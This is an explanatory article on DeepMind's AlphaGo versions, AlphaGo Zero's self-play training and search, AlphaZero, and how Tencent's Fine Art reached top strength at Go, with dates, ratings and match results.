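# AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and how long rivals took to match them at Go

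## What did DeepMind's Go programs do, and when was each made public?

AlphaGo is a computer program for the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, developed several versions of it, which beat the best human players in the world in 2016 and 2017. DeepMind described its methods in scientific papers but did not release the programs, so other groups had to build their own. They took about six months to two years to reach the same strength, depending on the version and the measure of strength. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date chosen, because DeepMind sometimes had a program running months before showing it to anyone, and sometimes showed a program months before explaining how it worked.

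### Go and how players measure strength

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. The ko rule prevents endless recapture by forbidding a player from immediately recreating the previous position. The game ends when both players pass, and the higher score wins. Under the Chinese rules that DeepMind used, each player scores their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. Komi was 7.5 in DeepMind's matches, and the half point prevents draws.

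Human Go ranks start at 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu, then climb through the amateur dan grades to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that reaches 9 (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). When unequal players meet, the weaker one can take Black and place handicap stones before the game starts. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of roughly one rank.

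Programs more often have an Elo rating, which converts a difference in points into a chance of winning. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 200-point lead thus means winning about 75% of games. A 230-point lead, about one amateur dan on the online server KGS, means winning 79%. Only differences in rating are meaningful, and only within one pool of players who have played each other or common opponents.

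Strong Go programs took much longer to develop than strong chess programs. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with about 250 and 150 in Go, so Go has vastly more possible continuations. Chess programs also cut their search short by scoring positions with a formula, and nobody had found a formula that worked for Go. From 2006 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead mainly along the moves that look best so far. They judged a position roughly, by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. The leading commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached 6 dan amateur on KGS, and the best open-source program, Pachi, reached 2 dan.

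### The 2016 design

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) kept MCTS and improved the two judgements it depends on: which moves are worth considering and who is winning. For each judgement they used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights.

The policy network takes a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, a process called self-play, and adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search,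 it won 85% of its games against Pachi.

The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind then generated over 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each. The error on new positions fell from 0.37 to 0.234, almost equal to the error on the training data.

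During a game, AlphaGo combines its policy and value networks using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each pass of the search, called a simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it, so the search also tries promising moves it has rarely visited. When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with both the value network and a rollout, which is a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy. This policy takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo averages the two evaluations and uses the result to update every move along the path. After many simulations, it plays the move it has visited most.

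Unexpectedly, the policy network trained only on human moves worked better inside the search than the stronger copy improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that humans consider a varied set of good moves, while self-play had trained the network to favour a single move. They also tested the program with parts removed. On one machine, the full program rated 2,890, compared with 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without rollouts. Training took about a month in all on 50 GPUs, the graphics chips commonly used to run neural networks.

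In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches AlphaGo in a course at Cornell, describes the program as built from fairly standard pieces. A specialist reading the 2016 paper would have recognised nearly all of them.

### The versions in order

DeepMind named the first two versions of AlphaGo after the people they beat. AlphaGo Fan played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, on 5–9 October 2015. It won the five formal games 5–0 and five faster, informal games 3–2. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the match private and sent its paper to *Nature*, which received it on 11 November and published it in the issue of 28 January 2016. The result and method became public together, about three and a half months after the match. In a tournament against other programs, the single-machine version won 494 of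 495 games. It also won 77% of games against the program Crazy Stone after giving it four handicap stones. The version that played Fan Hui was stronger still and ran on 176 GPUs across many machines.

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. The public saw this version as soon as it played, and the January paper had already described most of how it worked. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* listed the changes only in October 2017: larger networks, longer training, and a value network trained on games AlphaGo played using search, instead of games between policy networks playing without search. DeepMind repeated this process of playing games and retraining the value network several times. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

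Around New Year 2017, a third version played online unannounced under the account name Master and won all 60 of its games against top professionals. DeepMind then acknowledged that Master was AlphaGo. AlphaGo Master played in public once more, in Wuzhen, against the world number one, Ke Jie of China. Fortune (2017) dates the first two games to Tuesday 23 and Thursday 25 May, and Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported the third win on Saturday 27 May. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point, but that margin is a poor measure of the real gap in strength, since AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and tended to play safe once ahead.

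DeepMind's accounts of Master differ slightly. Andy Okun, reporting from Wuzhen, heard David Silver, the project's lead researcher, say that Master had trained entirely on games of earlier AlphaGo versions and ran on one TPU. According to the October 2017 paper, Master's training began with human games, and it played on four TPUs. The paper deserves more trust than notes from a talk, and the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), also lists four TPUs. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as the next version, but kept the rollouts and hand-designed inputs of AlphaGo Lee. Rivals could not read about this method until October, more than nine months after Master's 60 wins.

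AlphaGo Zero, the subject of that paper, learned from self-play alone, starting from random moves. DeepMind trained a smaller network for three days, which beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, and a larger one for 40 days, which beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Each player had two hours of thinking time in both matches. A rival that matched the three-day version had not necessarily matched the 40-day one. Neither version played a human in public.

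*Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero paper on 7 April 2017, accepted it on 13 September, and published it online on 18 October and in print a day later, according to the dates readers copied from the journal into the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* by pookpooi (2017). DeepMind therefore had some form of AlphaGo Zero more than six weeks before Master played Ke Jie. The April manuscript may not have included the 40-day run, because authors often add experiments while a journal reviews their work.

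AlphaZero, the last version, extended the method to other games more than it improved play at Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described it in a preprint of 5 December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applying one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. At Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40, a lead of roughly 70 Elo points. The researchers did not test it against the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, and noted that Master and AlphaGo Zero had ultimately trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee. The journal *Science* published the full paper in December 2018.

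| Version | In existence by | Shown to the public | Method published | Elo rating | Playing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | January 2016 | January 2016 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | March 2016 | January 2016; changes in October 2017 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | New Year 2017 | New Year 2017 | October 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | April 2017, in some form | October 2017 | October 2017 | 5,185 (40-day version) | 4 TPUs |
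| AlphaZero | December 2017 | December 2017 | December 2017; *Science*, December 2018 | None on this scale | 4 TPUs |

The ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper, where the programs had five seconds per move. They fit the match results well. A gap of 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and Master predicts about 87 wins in 100, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. It is harder to tell how the ratings relate to human strength, because programs that mostly play related programs get inflated ratings. DeepMind included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to limit this inflation, but the highest ratings still depend on very few games against humans. The chip counts are also imprecise. When the paper came out, Hideki Kato, a developer of the Japanese program DeepZenGo, objected that it should have specified which generation of TPU DeepMind had used, since the two generations differed a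 great deal.

According to Okun's report, Silver also described this progress in handicap stones, telling the Wuzhen audience that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Based on the published ratings, a stone would equal about 300 Elo points in the first comparison, 200 in the second and 370 in the third, so a stone does not match a fixed number of Elo points at this level. Silver also warned that a handicap between programs might not translate into the same handicap against humans.

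### Retirement, and what DeepMind released

On the day of the last game against Ke Jie, Hassabis and Silver announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that AlphaGo would play no more matches. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, wanted the team to move on to scientific problems. As a parting gift, the company published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself at full match length, releasing ten a day. It also promised one more paper and hoped other developers would "pick up the baton" and build strong programs of their own.

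Rivals would have to work from the papers to match the programs. The American Go Association reported that DeepMind had no plan to release AlphaGo widely. In October the company offered AlphaGo Zero's games for download, but according to press reports collected in pookpooi's thread, it was keeping the code private, and Hassabis expected outside researchers to reproduce parts of the work from the description. DeepMind also did not release the trained weights, which would have let anyone with suitable hardware run the program immediately. Much later it released a new implementation of the AlphaZero algorithm, which Birchfield pointed out to a chess programming forum in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*.

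When DeepMind retired AlphaGo, Hassabis already rated two other programs, DeepZenGo and the Chinese company Tencent's Fine Art, at around 9 dan. Neither they nor any later rival played a public match against Master or AlphaGo Zero. Every estimate of when a rival caught up therefore relies on results against human opponents, published game records, or copies that other people built from the papers.

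## How does AlphaGo Zero learn from playing itself?

AlphaGo Zero starts with a neural network whose weights are random. The program plays games against itself, choosing every move with Monte Carlo tree search. It then trains the network to predict, for each position in those games, which moves the search ranked highest and which player went on to win. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for the next round of training.

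The cycle needs no human games because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. A computer can list the legal moves in any position, play one and score the final board. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, said in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, that human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, which a computer has no simple way to judge. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which count a player's stones plus the empty points that connect only to that player's stones. A game also ended if one player resigned or if it reached 722 moves.

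The program could therefore produce correctly labelled training games for as long as the hardware ran. A group copying AlphaGo Zero needed no data from DeepMind or anyone else, but generating the games took a lot of computing.

### The network

Earlier versions of AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, but AlphaGo Zero has one network that does both jobs. Its input consists of 17 grids the size of the board. Eight show the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones in those positions, and one shows which colour is to play. The network needs the recent positions because the ko rule forbids repetition, and it needs the colour because White receives komi. In an online Q&A in October 2017, Silver added that the history also shows where the opponent has just played, which helps direct attention to important areas.

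Most of the network is a stack of residual blocks. Each block has two layers that detect small patterns everywhere on the board, and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Because of the shortcut, a block only has to learn a correction to the previous blocks' output, which makes deep networks easier to train. At the end, the network splits into two branches. One outputs p, a list of probabilities for the 362 moves (the 361 points and a pass). The other outputs v, a number between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.

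### The training loop

In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It evaluates new positions with the network alone, whereas AlphaGo Fan also used rollouts. After the search, the program converts the number of visits to each possible move into search probabilities, written π.

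Two sources of randomness keep the games varied. For the first 30 moves, the program picks each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it. After that, it always plays the most visited move. At the start of each search, the program also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try moves the network would have ignored. The search can still reject bad ones.

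The program stores each position with the search probabilities π and the game's winner, z. The value of z is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. DeepMind kept the latest 500,000 games, and each new round replaced only 5% of them.

Training draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from these games. For each batch, gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The error, or loss, for one position is:

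l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second compares the network's move probabilities, p, with those from the search, π. It multiplies the logarithm of each network probability by the corresponding search probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This term is smallest when p equals π. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual positions. In it, θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. DeepMind set c to 0.0001, so the penalty is mild.

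After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one, with both using 1,600 simulations per move. It must win more than 55% of them to replace the current best in generating self-play games. A network of equal strength would pass by luck only about once in 50 attempts. If the new network fails, the old one keeps generating games and training continues. Self-play, training and testing run at the same time on different machines.

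### How the search chooses moves: an example

As in AlphaGo Fan, each simulation repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from the viewpoint of the player choosing, and U is the bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). With P as the network's probability for the move and N as its number of visits, the full formula, as Silver and colleagues give it, is:

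U = c_puct × P × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. If it is too low, the search settles on a move too early, and if it is too high, the search spreads its simulations too widely to look far ahead. DeepMind did not publish its value. Facebook researchers later rebuilt the system as an open-source program, and *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports better results with a value of 1.5 than with 0.5 or 5.

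Suppose that a position has three possible moves, A, B and C, that c_puct is 1.5, and that 100 simulations have already passed through these moves. These numbers are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.148 | 0.198 |
| B | 0.30 | 35 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.250 | 0.150 |

For move B, for instance, U is 1.5 × 0.30 × 10 / 36 = 0.125. B has the highest total, so the next simulation goes through B. The network gave A twice B's probability, but the positions after B have scored better. C has the largest bonus because few simulations have gone through it, but its poor results outweigh the bonus.

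The simulation continues below B, choosing moves by the same rule, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Suppose the network evaluates this position at 0.48 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The search includes this value in B's average, which rises from 0.12 to 0.13, and B's visit count rises to 36. B still has the highest total, so the next simulation also goes through B.

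Now suppose the search finishes with 320 visits to A, 1,248 to B and 32 to C. Dividing these counts by the total, 1,600, gives a training target of 0.20 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.02 for C. The network's probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the policy term of the loss is 1.09. If the network matched the target exactly, this term would fall to its minimum of 0.59. One training step moves the network's probabilities only slightly toward the target.

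Suppose also that the network predicted v = 0.10 for this position, and the player chose B but lost the game. The value term is then (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21, and training lowers the network's estimate of the position. Training still raises the probability of B, because the target for moves comes from the search, not the game's result.

### Why the search is a better teacher than the network

The network evaluates a position in one step. The search checks that evaluation by examining many continuations and evaluating the resulting positions, where the consequences of a move are often clearer. It also averages these evaluations, so many of the network's individual errors cancel out.

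Training then teaches the network to predict the results of the search, so it can produce similar results without searching. The next search uses the improved network and gets even better results. The essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the network as chasing a moving target, because every improvement in the network also improves the search it is learning to predict.

The finished program's ratings show both effects. The 40-day network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used search. Without search, it was therefore almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan was with search. Search added more than 2,000 points, but that overstates its advantage during training, when the program had 0.4 seconds per move instead of five. Tian and colleagues also found that their finished network gained about 200 Elo points each time they doubled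 the number of simulations.

Search also gives more precise feedback than the result of a game. AlphaGo Fan's self-play training favoured the moves that led to wins, but players can make bad moves in games they win and good moves in games they lose. With about 200 moves in a game and only one result, it takes many games to find out which moves mattered. Search gives AlphaGo Zero a separate target for every move, even in games it loses. Jang compared this to showing a driver how to steer back onto the road from wherever the car ended up.

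Many researchers were surprised that the training was so stable. Programs that learn only by playing themselves often forget how to handle situations they no longer meet, or learn tricks that work only against their own weaknesses. Silver credited the search, because it improves the moves substantially before the network learns from them. Thomas Anthony agreed. His team had independently developed a very similar method called Expert Iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. Their training stayed stable even without data from earlier rounds, random noise, or rotated and reflected boards, so those features probably didn't explain the stability. Anthony suggested that search finds the correct reply to a trick before the network has learned to depend on it.

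However, Jang told Dwarkesh Podcast that the search can recommend worse moves than the network if the value estimates are poor or there are too few simulations. This matters most at the beginning of training, when the network's evaluations are random. The search then gets reliable information only from the final moves of a game, where it can reach the end and count the score. Tian and colleagues checked whether the network therefore learns the endgame first and the opening last. They found that the opening lagged somewhat, but the network learned the middle game and endgame at almost the same rate.

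Later theoretical work helps to explain why visit counts make a good target. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) showed that they approximate the move probabilities that maximize expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's own probabilities. The penalty stops the search from abandoning the network's probabilities because of a few lucky evaluations. The approximation improves with more simulations. When there are few, the exact solution is a better target than the visit counts, according to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026).

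### The two training runs

DeepMind's first full run used a network of 20 residual blocks and lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself and trained on 700,000 batches of positions. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. The version trained for 72 hours beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played mainly to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a simple chasing sequence that can run across the whole board, and human players learn it in their first lessons.

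Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. It was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. In professional games, the self-play network predicted the players' moves less often than the human-trained one, 49.0% of the time compared with 54.3%, so its greater strength did not come from imitating professionals more closely. It predicted the winners more accurately, with an error of 0.177 compared with 0.207.

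The second run started again from random weights, with a network of 40 residual blocks. It lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games and 3.1 million training batches. The resulting version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. DeepMind increased both the network size and the training time, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Neither run involved human intervention once it had begun, but DeepMind used earlier runs to choose the search settings for both. It tuned the settings for the three-day run automatically on a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run on the network from the three-day run. Other groups had to find suitable settings themselves.

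### How much came from the network's design

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in both its network and its training method. To isolate the network's effect, DeepMind trained four versions of the network on the same 2 million self-play games. Two used AlphaGo Lee's 12-layer design, and two used 20 residual blocks. In each pair, one had separate networks for policy and value, and the other combined them. Each version then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

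Residual networks added over 600 Elo points, though this gain includes the effect of depth, since 20 blocks contain about three times as many layers as the older design. Combining policy and value in one network added about another 600. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners. It was also faster, because one calculation provided both outputs, but Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that learning two tasks at once had produced a more general representation of positions.

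These are large differences. For comparison, AlphaGo Master was about 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, although ratings from separate tournaments do not add up exactly. Much of the progress after the Lee Sedol match may therefore have come from the network's design. Image recognition researchers had already published residual networks, and Tristan Cazenave was applying them to Go at the same time as DeepMind. A rival could have adopted them before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, but would have had less reason to combine policy and value in one network.

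### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero kept the same basic cycle and loss but removed the 400-game test. Silver and colleagues trained a single network continuously and always used its latest weights for self-play, even if they were no better than the previous ones. They also halved the search to 800 simulations per move.

Other changes made the method suitable for chess and shogi. AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, which allows for draws but makes no real difference in Go. It also didn't use the Go board's symmetry, whereas AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, and had randomly rotated or reflected positions during the search. AlphaZero used almost the same settings for every game, without tuning the search specially for Go.

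DeepMind published two sets of figures for AlphaZero's training at Go. In the December 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours and overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. In the 2018 journal paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported 13 days of training, with AlphaZero overtaking AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours. That took 74,000 training steps in the journal paper and 165,000 in the preprint, so the figures must describe different runs. The final strength was almost the same, with AlphaZero winning 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero in the journal paper and 60% in the preprint. Comparisons between AlphaZero's training time and a rival's depend heavily on which paper they use.

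Removing the test made the system simpler and may have made it much faster. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's method and one with AlphaZero's, and the AlphaZero version won all 100 games. On their hardware, AlphaZero's method also generated games more than five times as fast. However, in their version of AlphaGo Zero's method, the self-play machines abandoned unfinished games whenever a new network arrived. DeepMind described self-play, training and testing as running independently, so it probably benefited less than the 100–0 result suggests. Without the test, successive networks may play different parts of the same game, but Tian and colleagues found that this did little harm, since their stored games already came from more than 25 different networks.

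## How did Tencent's Fine Art reach the top of the game in a year?

Fine Art, or Jueyi in Chinese, is a Go program made by Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat and QQ. Tencent began work on it in early 2016, using DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper as a guide. By March 2017 Fine Art was winning most of its games against world champions and had won the annual computer Go tournament in Tokyo. It reached this level without the AlphaGo Zero paper, which appeared seven months later.

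### From a message to a tournament

On 28 January 2016, Yao Xing, a vice president of Tencent, messaged Liu Yongsheng, an engineering manager there, to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program. If not, Yao suggested, he could start with chess. DeepMind's paper had come out that day, as gamesorry (2017) pointed out in *Games from 10th UEC Cup* on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Liu later told the technology news site Synced that he had no clear idea of the subject at the time and read about it over the Chinese New Year holiday. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu still wanted to do more research, but promised a demonstration within a month. It was ready on 4 March. Tencent made the project official and assembled a team at the end of March, two weeks after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

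| Date | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demo, about 5 kyu | Tencent's word only |
| End of June 2016 | Stronger than amateur 6 dan | Tencent's word only |
| 23 August 2016 | First win over a professional | Online game |
| 4 September 2016 | Eight straight wins against the professional Ko Reibun | Online games |
| 2 November 2016 | Win over a world champion, Jiang Weijie | Online game |
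| 19 November 2016 | One win and one loss against Ke Jie | Online games |
| 28 November 2016 | Five wins and one loss against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player | Online games |
| From 14 February 2017 | About 90% wins against national and world champions | Online games, Tencent's count |
| 18–19 March 2017 | All 11 games won at the UEC Cup | Public tournament |

The online games took place on Fox Go, which Tencent owns. Fine Art played there under several other names from August and under its own name from 1 November. On 3 March 2017 it became the first account to reach 10 dan on the server. According to gamesorry, the rank required at least 18 wins in 20 recent games against the server's better 9-dan players. Ke Jie reached 10 dan there later, so the rank alone does not show that Fine Art was stronger than human players.

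Synced reported 406 wins and 128 losses for Fine Art up to 9 March, while the forum timeline lists 388 wins and 121 losses up to 18 March. The later total is smaller, so the two counts probably cover different accounts. Both give a win rate of 76%, which understates the program's strength by March because it includes seven months of games by weaker versions.

Fine Art's results against Ke Jie changed suddenly. *Ke Jie vs Fine Art* (ez4u, 2017) counts about seven wins for Ke and one for Fine Art in their games on the server up to 10 February, then 13 straight wins for Fine Art from 14 February. Quartz attributed the change to an update that month. If so, a large part of the year's progress came from a single new version. Liu did not tell Synced what was in the update.

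### The 2017 UEC Cup

Fine Art's first test away from Tencent's own server was the Computer Go UEC Cup, which the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo had held every year since 2007. The tenth cup had 30 entrants, including the French program Crazy Stone, Japan's DeepZenGo and Facebook's Darkforest, as Yang reported in *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go*. Fine Art won seven games on the first day and four on the second. It beat DeepZenGo twice, and the final lasted 196 moves and 29 minutes. Liu said both games were level for the first 100 moves. A week later Fine Art won an even game against Ichiriki Ryo, a young Japanese 7 dan, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI beats top Go masters* (2017).

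AlphaGo did not take part, and Synced reported that DeepMind had declined an invitation. The entrants also ran on unequal hardware. The organisers used to require competitors to bring a computer drawing no more than 1,000 watts, but by 2017 they allowed programs to run on remote machines. Hideki Kato of the DeepZenGo team said his program used four Nvidia Titan X GPUs and that Fine Art beat it easily. Forum members asked what hardware Fine Art used, but nobody knew. The 11 wins show that Fine Art was the strongest entrant, but part of its lead over DeepZenGo may have come from faster machines.

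Fine Art was still weaker than AlphaGo Master, at least against humans. Master had won all 60 of its online games around New Year. In an event on Fox Go in April, Fine Art had won 16 games and lost 3 against the server's top players by the 20th, according to the forum thread started by Bohdan (2017), *FineArt against Chinese pros*. It often had more than 45 of its 60 minutes left when its opponent's main time ran out, so it might have done better by using more of its time.

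Bohdan said one of the losses, to Dang Yifei, happened because Fine Art failed to calculate that Dang could kill one of its groups. He advised professionals to make the game as complicated as possible. Another forum member, lightvector, explained why that might work. A value network judges the whole board at once, much as a strong player does by feel, and Go programs had just become very good at this. But whether a large surrounded group lives or dies can depend on one exact sequence of moves, which only the search can find. Liu had said Fine Art was much better than many other programs at capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, but top professionals could still beat it in a complicated fight.

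### The method, according to Tencent

Nearly everything known about how Fine Art worked comes from Liu's interview with Synced. He said the overall architecture "more or less follows" the one in DeepMind's January 2016 paper. Fine Art had a policy network and a value network, used Monte Carlo tree search, and trained on human games and self-play.

Liu said Tencent had made the value network more accurate, which gave Fine Art better judgement of the whole board, and had found ways to generate better self-play games for training. He did not explain how Tencent had done either. The two improvements may be connected, since a value network learns from the results of self-play games, and better play makes those results a more reliable guide to who was winning. DeepMind had improved AlphaGo Lee's value network in much the same way, but did not say so until October 2017. Tencent may have found something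 similar on its own, though its public statements are too vague to tell.

Tencent also gave a lot of credit to professional players. This puzzled the interviewers, because AlphaGo's training ran automatically, with no obvious role for a human adviser. Liu replied that Fine Art contained no hand-written rules. Professionals helped evaluate it. Once ordinary players could no longer beat the program, the team could not easily tell how strong it was or what was wrong with it, so professionals studied its games, found its mistakes, and helped work out their causes and possible remedies. Tencent invited Luo Xihe, a professional 9 dan, to be a regular training partner, and Fine Art played more than 100 well-known players on Fox Go. Tencent owned that popular server, and a group without one would have had trouble arranging those games.

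The team had 13 people, about half of whom developed the algorithm while the rest worked on applying it. Some loved Go, and others knew nothing about it. They were part of the AI Lab that Tencent had founded in 2016, which already employed more than 50 scientists and 200 engineers.

Liu said that Fine Art had not won through computing power. It had a centralized version and a distributed version, which ran on many machines, and the two were close in strength. He said that even the distributed version used fewer resources than DeepMind had published, but he gave no numbers. DeepMind's paper listed 176 GPUs for the distributed AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, so Fine Art could have used less hardware than that and still used a great deal. Liu also seems to have been talking about the machines used to play a game. About training, he said only that Tencent's cloud computing service had generated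 high-quality data. He didn't say how much, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computing power it took to train Fine Art.

After the UEC Cup, both Yao and Liu said Tencent would publish Fine Art's technical details and data in academic papers to help other developers. Those papers do not appear to have come out. Outside witnesses can confirm Fine Art's playing record, but the claims about its value network, self-play data and hardware still come only from Tencent.

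### Fine Art after the AlphaGo Zero paper

In November 2017, four weeks after DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper, an account called Fuheyuqi appeared on Fox Go. kris (2017), in *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable*, identified it as a new version of Fine Art. Between 15 and 23 November it won 99 of 100 games and lost only to Ke Jie. Its human opponents had one minute of main time and then three 30-second periods, and such fast games favour computers. In the hundredth game, which was slower, the new version gave two handicap stones to the version that had won the UEC Cup, and beat it. The forum member pookpooi took this as an improvement of two stones in eight months, but one game is weak evidence for that.

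Fine Art was also playing handicap games at slower speeds, mostly with 20 to 60 minutes of main time. Pookpooi counted the results of recent ones:

| Handicap stones given | Games counted | Fine Art's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 78% |
| 3 | 100 | 65% |
| 4 | 50 | 44% |

The opponents all held 9-dan accounts on the server, but they were not necessarily professionals. Many such accounts belong to strong amateurs, as sorin pointed out in another thread on the forum, *19th Nongshim Cup*.

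The results of January 2018 are stronger evidence of Fine Art's strength because its opponents were professionals. Tencent upgraded the program on 10 January. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that it had since played 34 games against professionals, giving two stones in each, and had won 30. Its wins included a game of only 77 moves against Ke Jie on 17 January. Ke admitted that Fine Art was as strong as he was even after giving him two stones.

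The handicap was smaller than it sounds, however. According to Uberdude, in *The Reign of Ke Jie*, Ke took two stones but still gave komi, which the weaker player normally does not do in a handicap game. If a komi of 7.5 points makes up for Black's first move, moving first is worth 7.5 points, and an extra move is worth about 15, because it turns a 7.5-point disadvantage into a 7.5-point advantage. Two stones without komi are therefore worth about 22.5 points to Black, 7.5 for moving first and 15 for the extra stone. Giving komi reduces this to about 15. Ke had about two-thirds of a normal two-stone handicap, which is still a very large advantage for one of the best players in the world.

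Tencent does not seem to have said publicly which method the later versions of Fine Art used. The timing makes a switch to AlphaGo Zero's method plausible. DeepMind had trained its smaller version in three days, so Tencent, which had its own cloud service, could have made good use of the weeks between the paper and the November version, and had almost three months before the January upgrade. But pookpooi's handicap games date from October, and the paper appeared only on the 18th of that month. Fine Art was therefore probably giving two and three stones to strong players before its developers could have trained a new program from DeepMind's description, so some of the improvement must have had another source.

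Another Tencent team, WeChat's translation engineers, openly built PhoenixGo from the AlphaGo Zero paper, and it won a tournament in late April 2018 in which Fine Art also played, according to 李 and 路 (2018), in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文*. Also in April, Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national team. That summer, according to Chiculture, Fine Art won Tencent's own World AI Go Competition without losing to any other program.

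Professionals could still beat Fine Art with a handicap. On 21 November 2018, Li Qincheng, who had just beaten Ke Jie to win Tencent's tournament for human players, took two stones against Fine Art and won convincingly. One forum member who had watched thought that Li, too, gave 7.5 points of komi. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, thought that Fine Art got into a bad fight early on, where Li had a clear goal and a human could calculate the moves. Fine Art therefore never had the chance to catch up slowly through better judgement.

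Programs trained on even games also have trouble with handicap games. Uberdude gave the example of Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which put White's chance of winning at 0.4% before the first move of a game with two stones and full komi. Another program, Leela Zero, put it at 12%. These estimates assume that Black makes few mistakes, and a program that calculates it has almost no chance of winning has little basis for choosing between moves.

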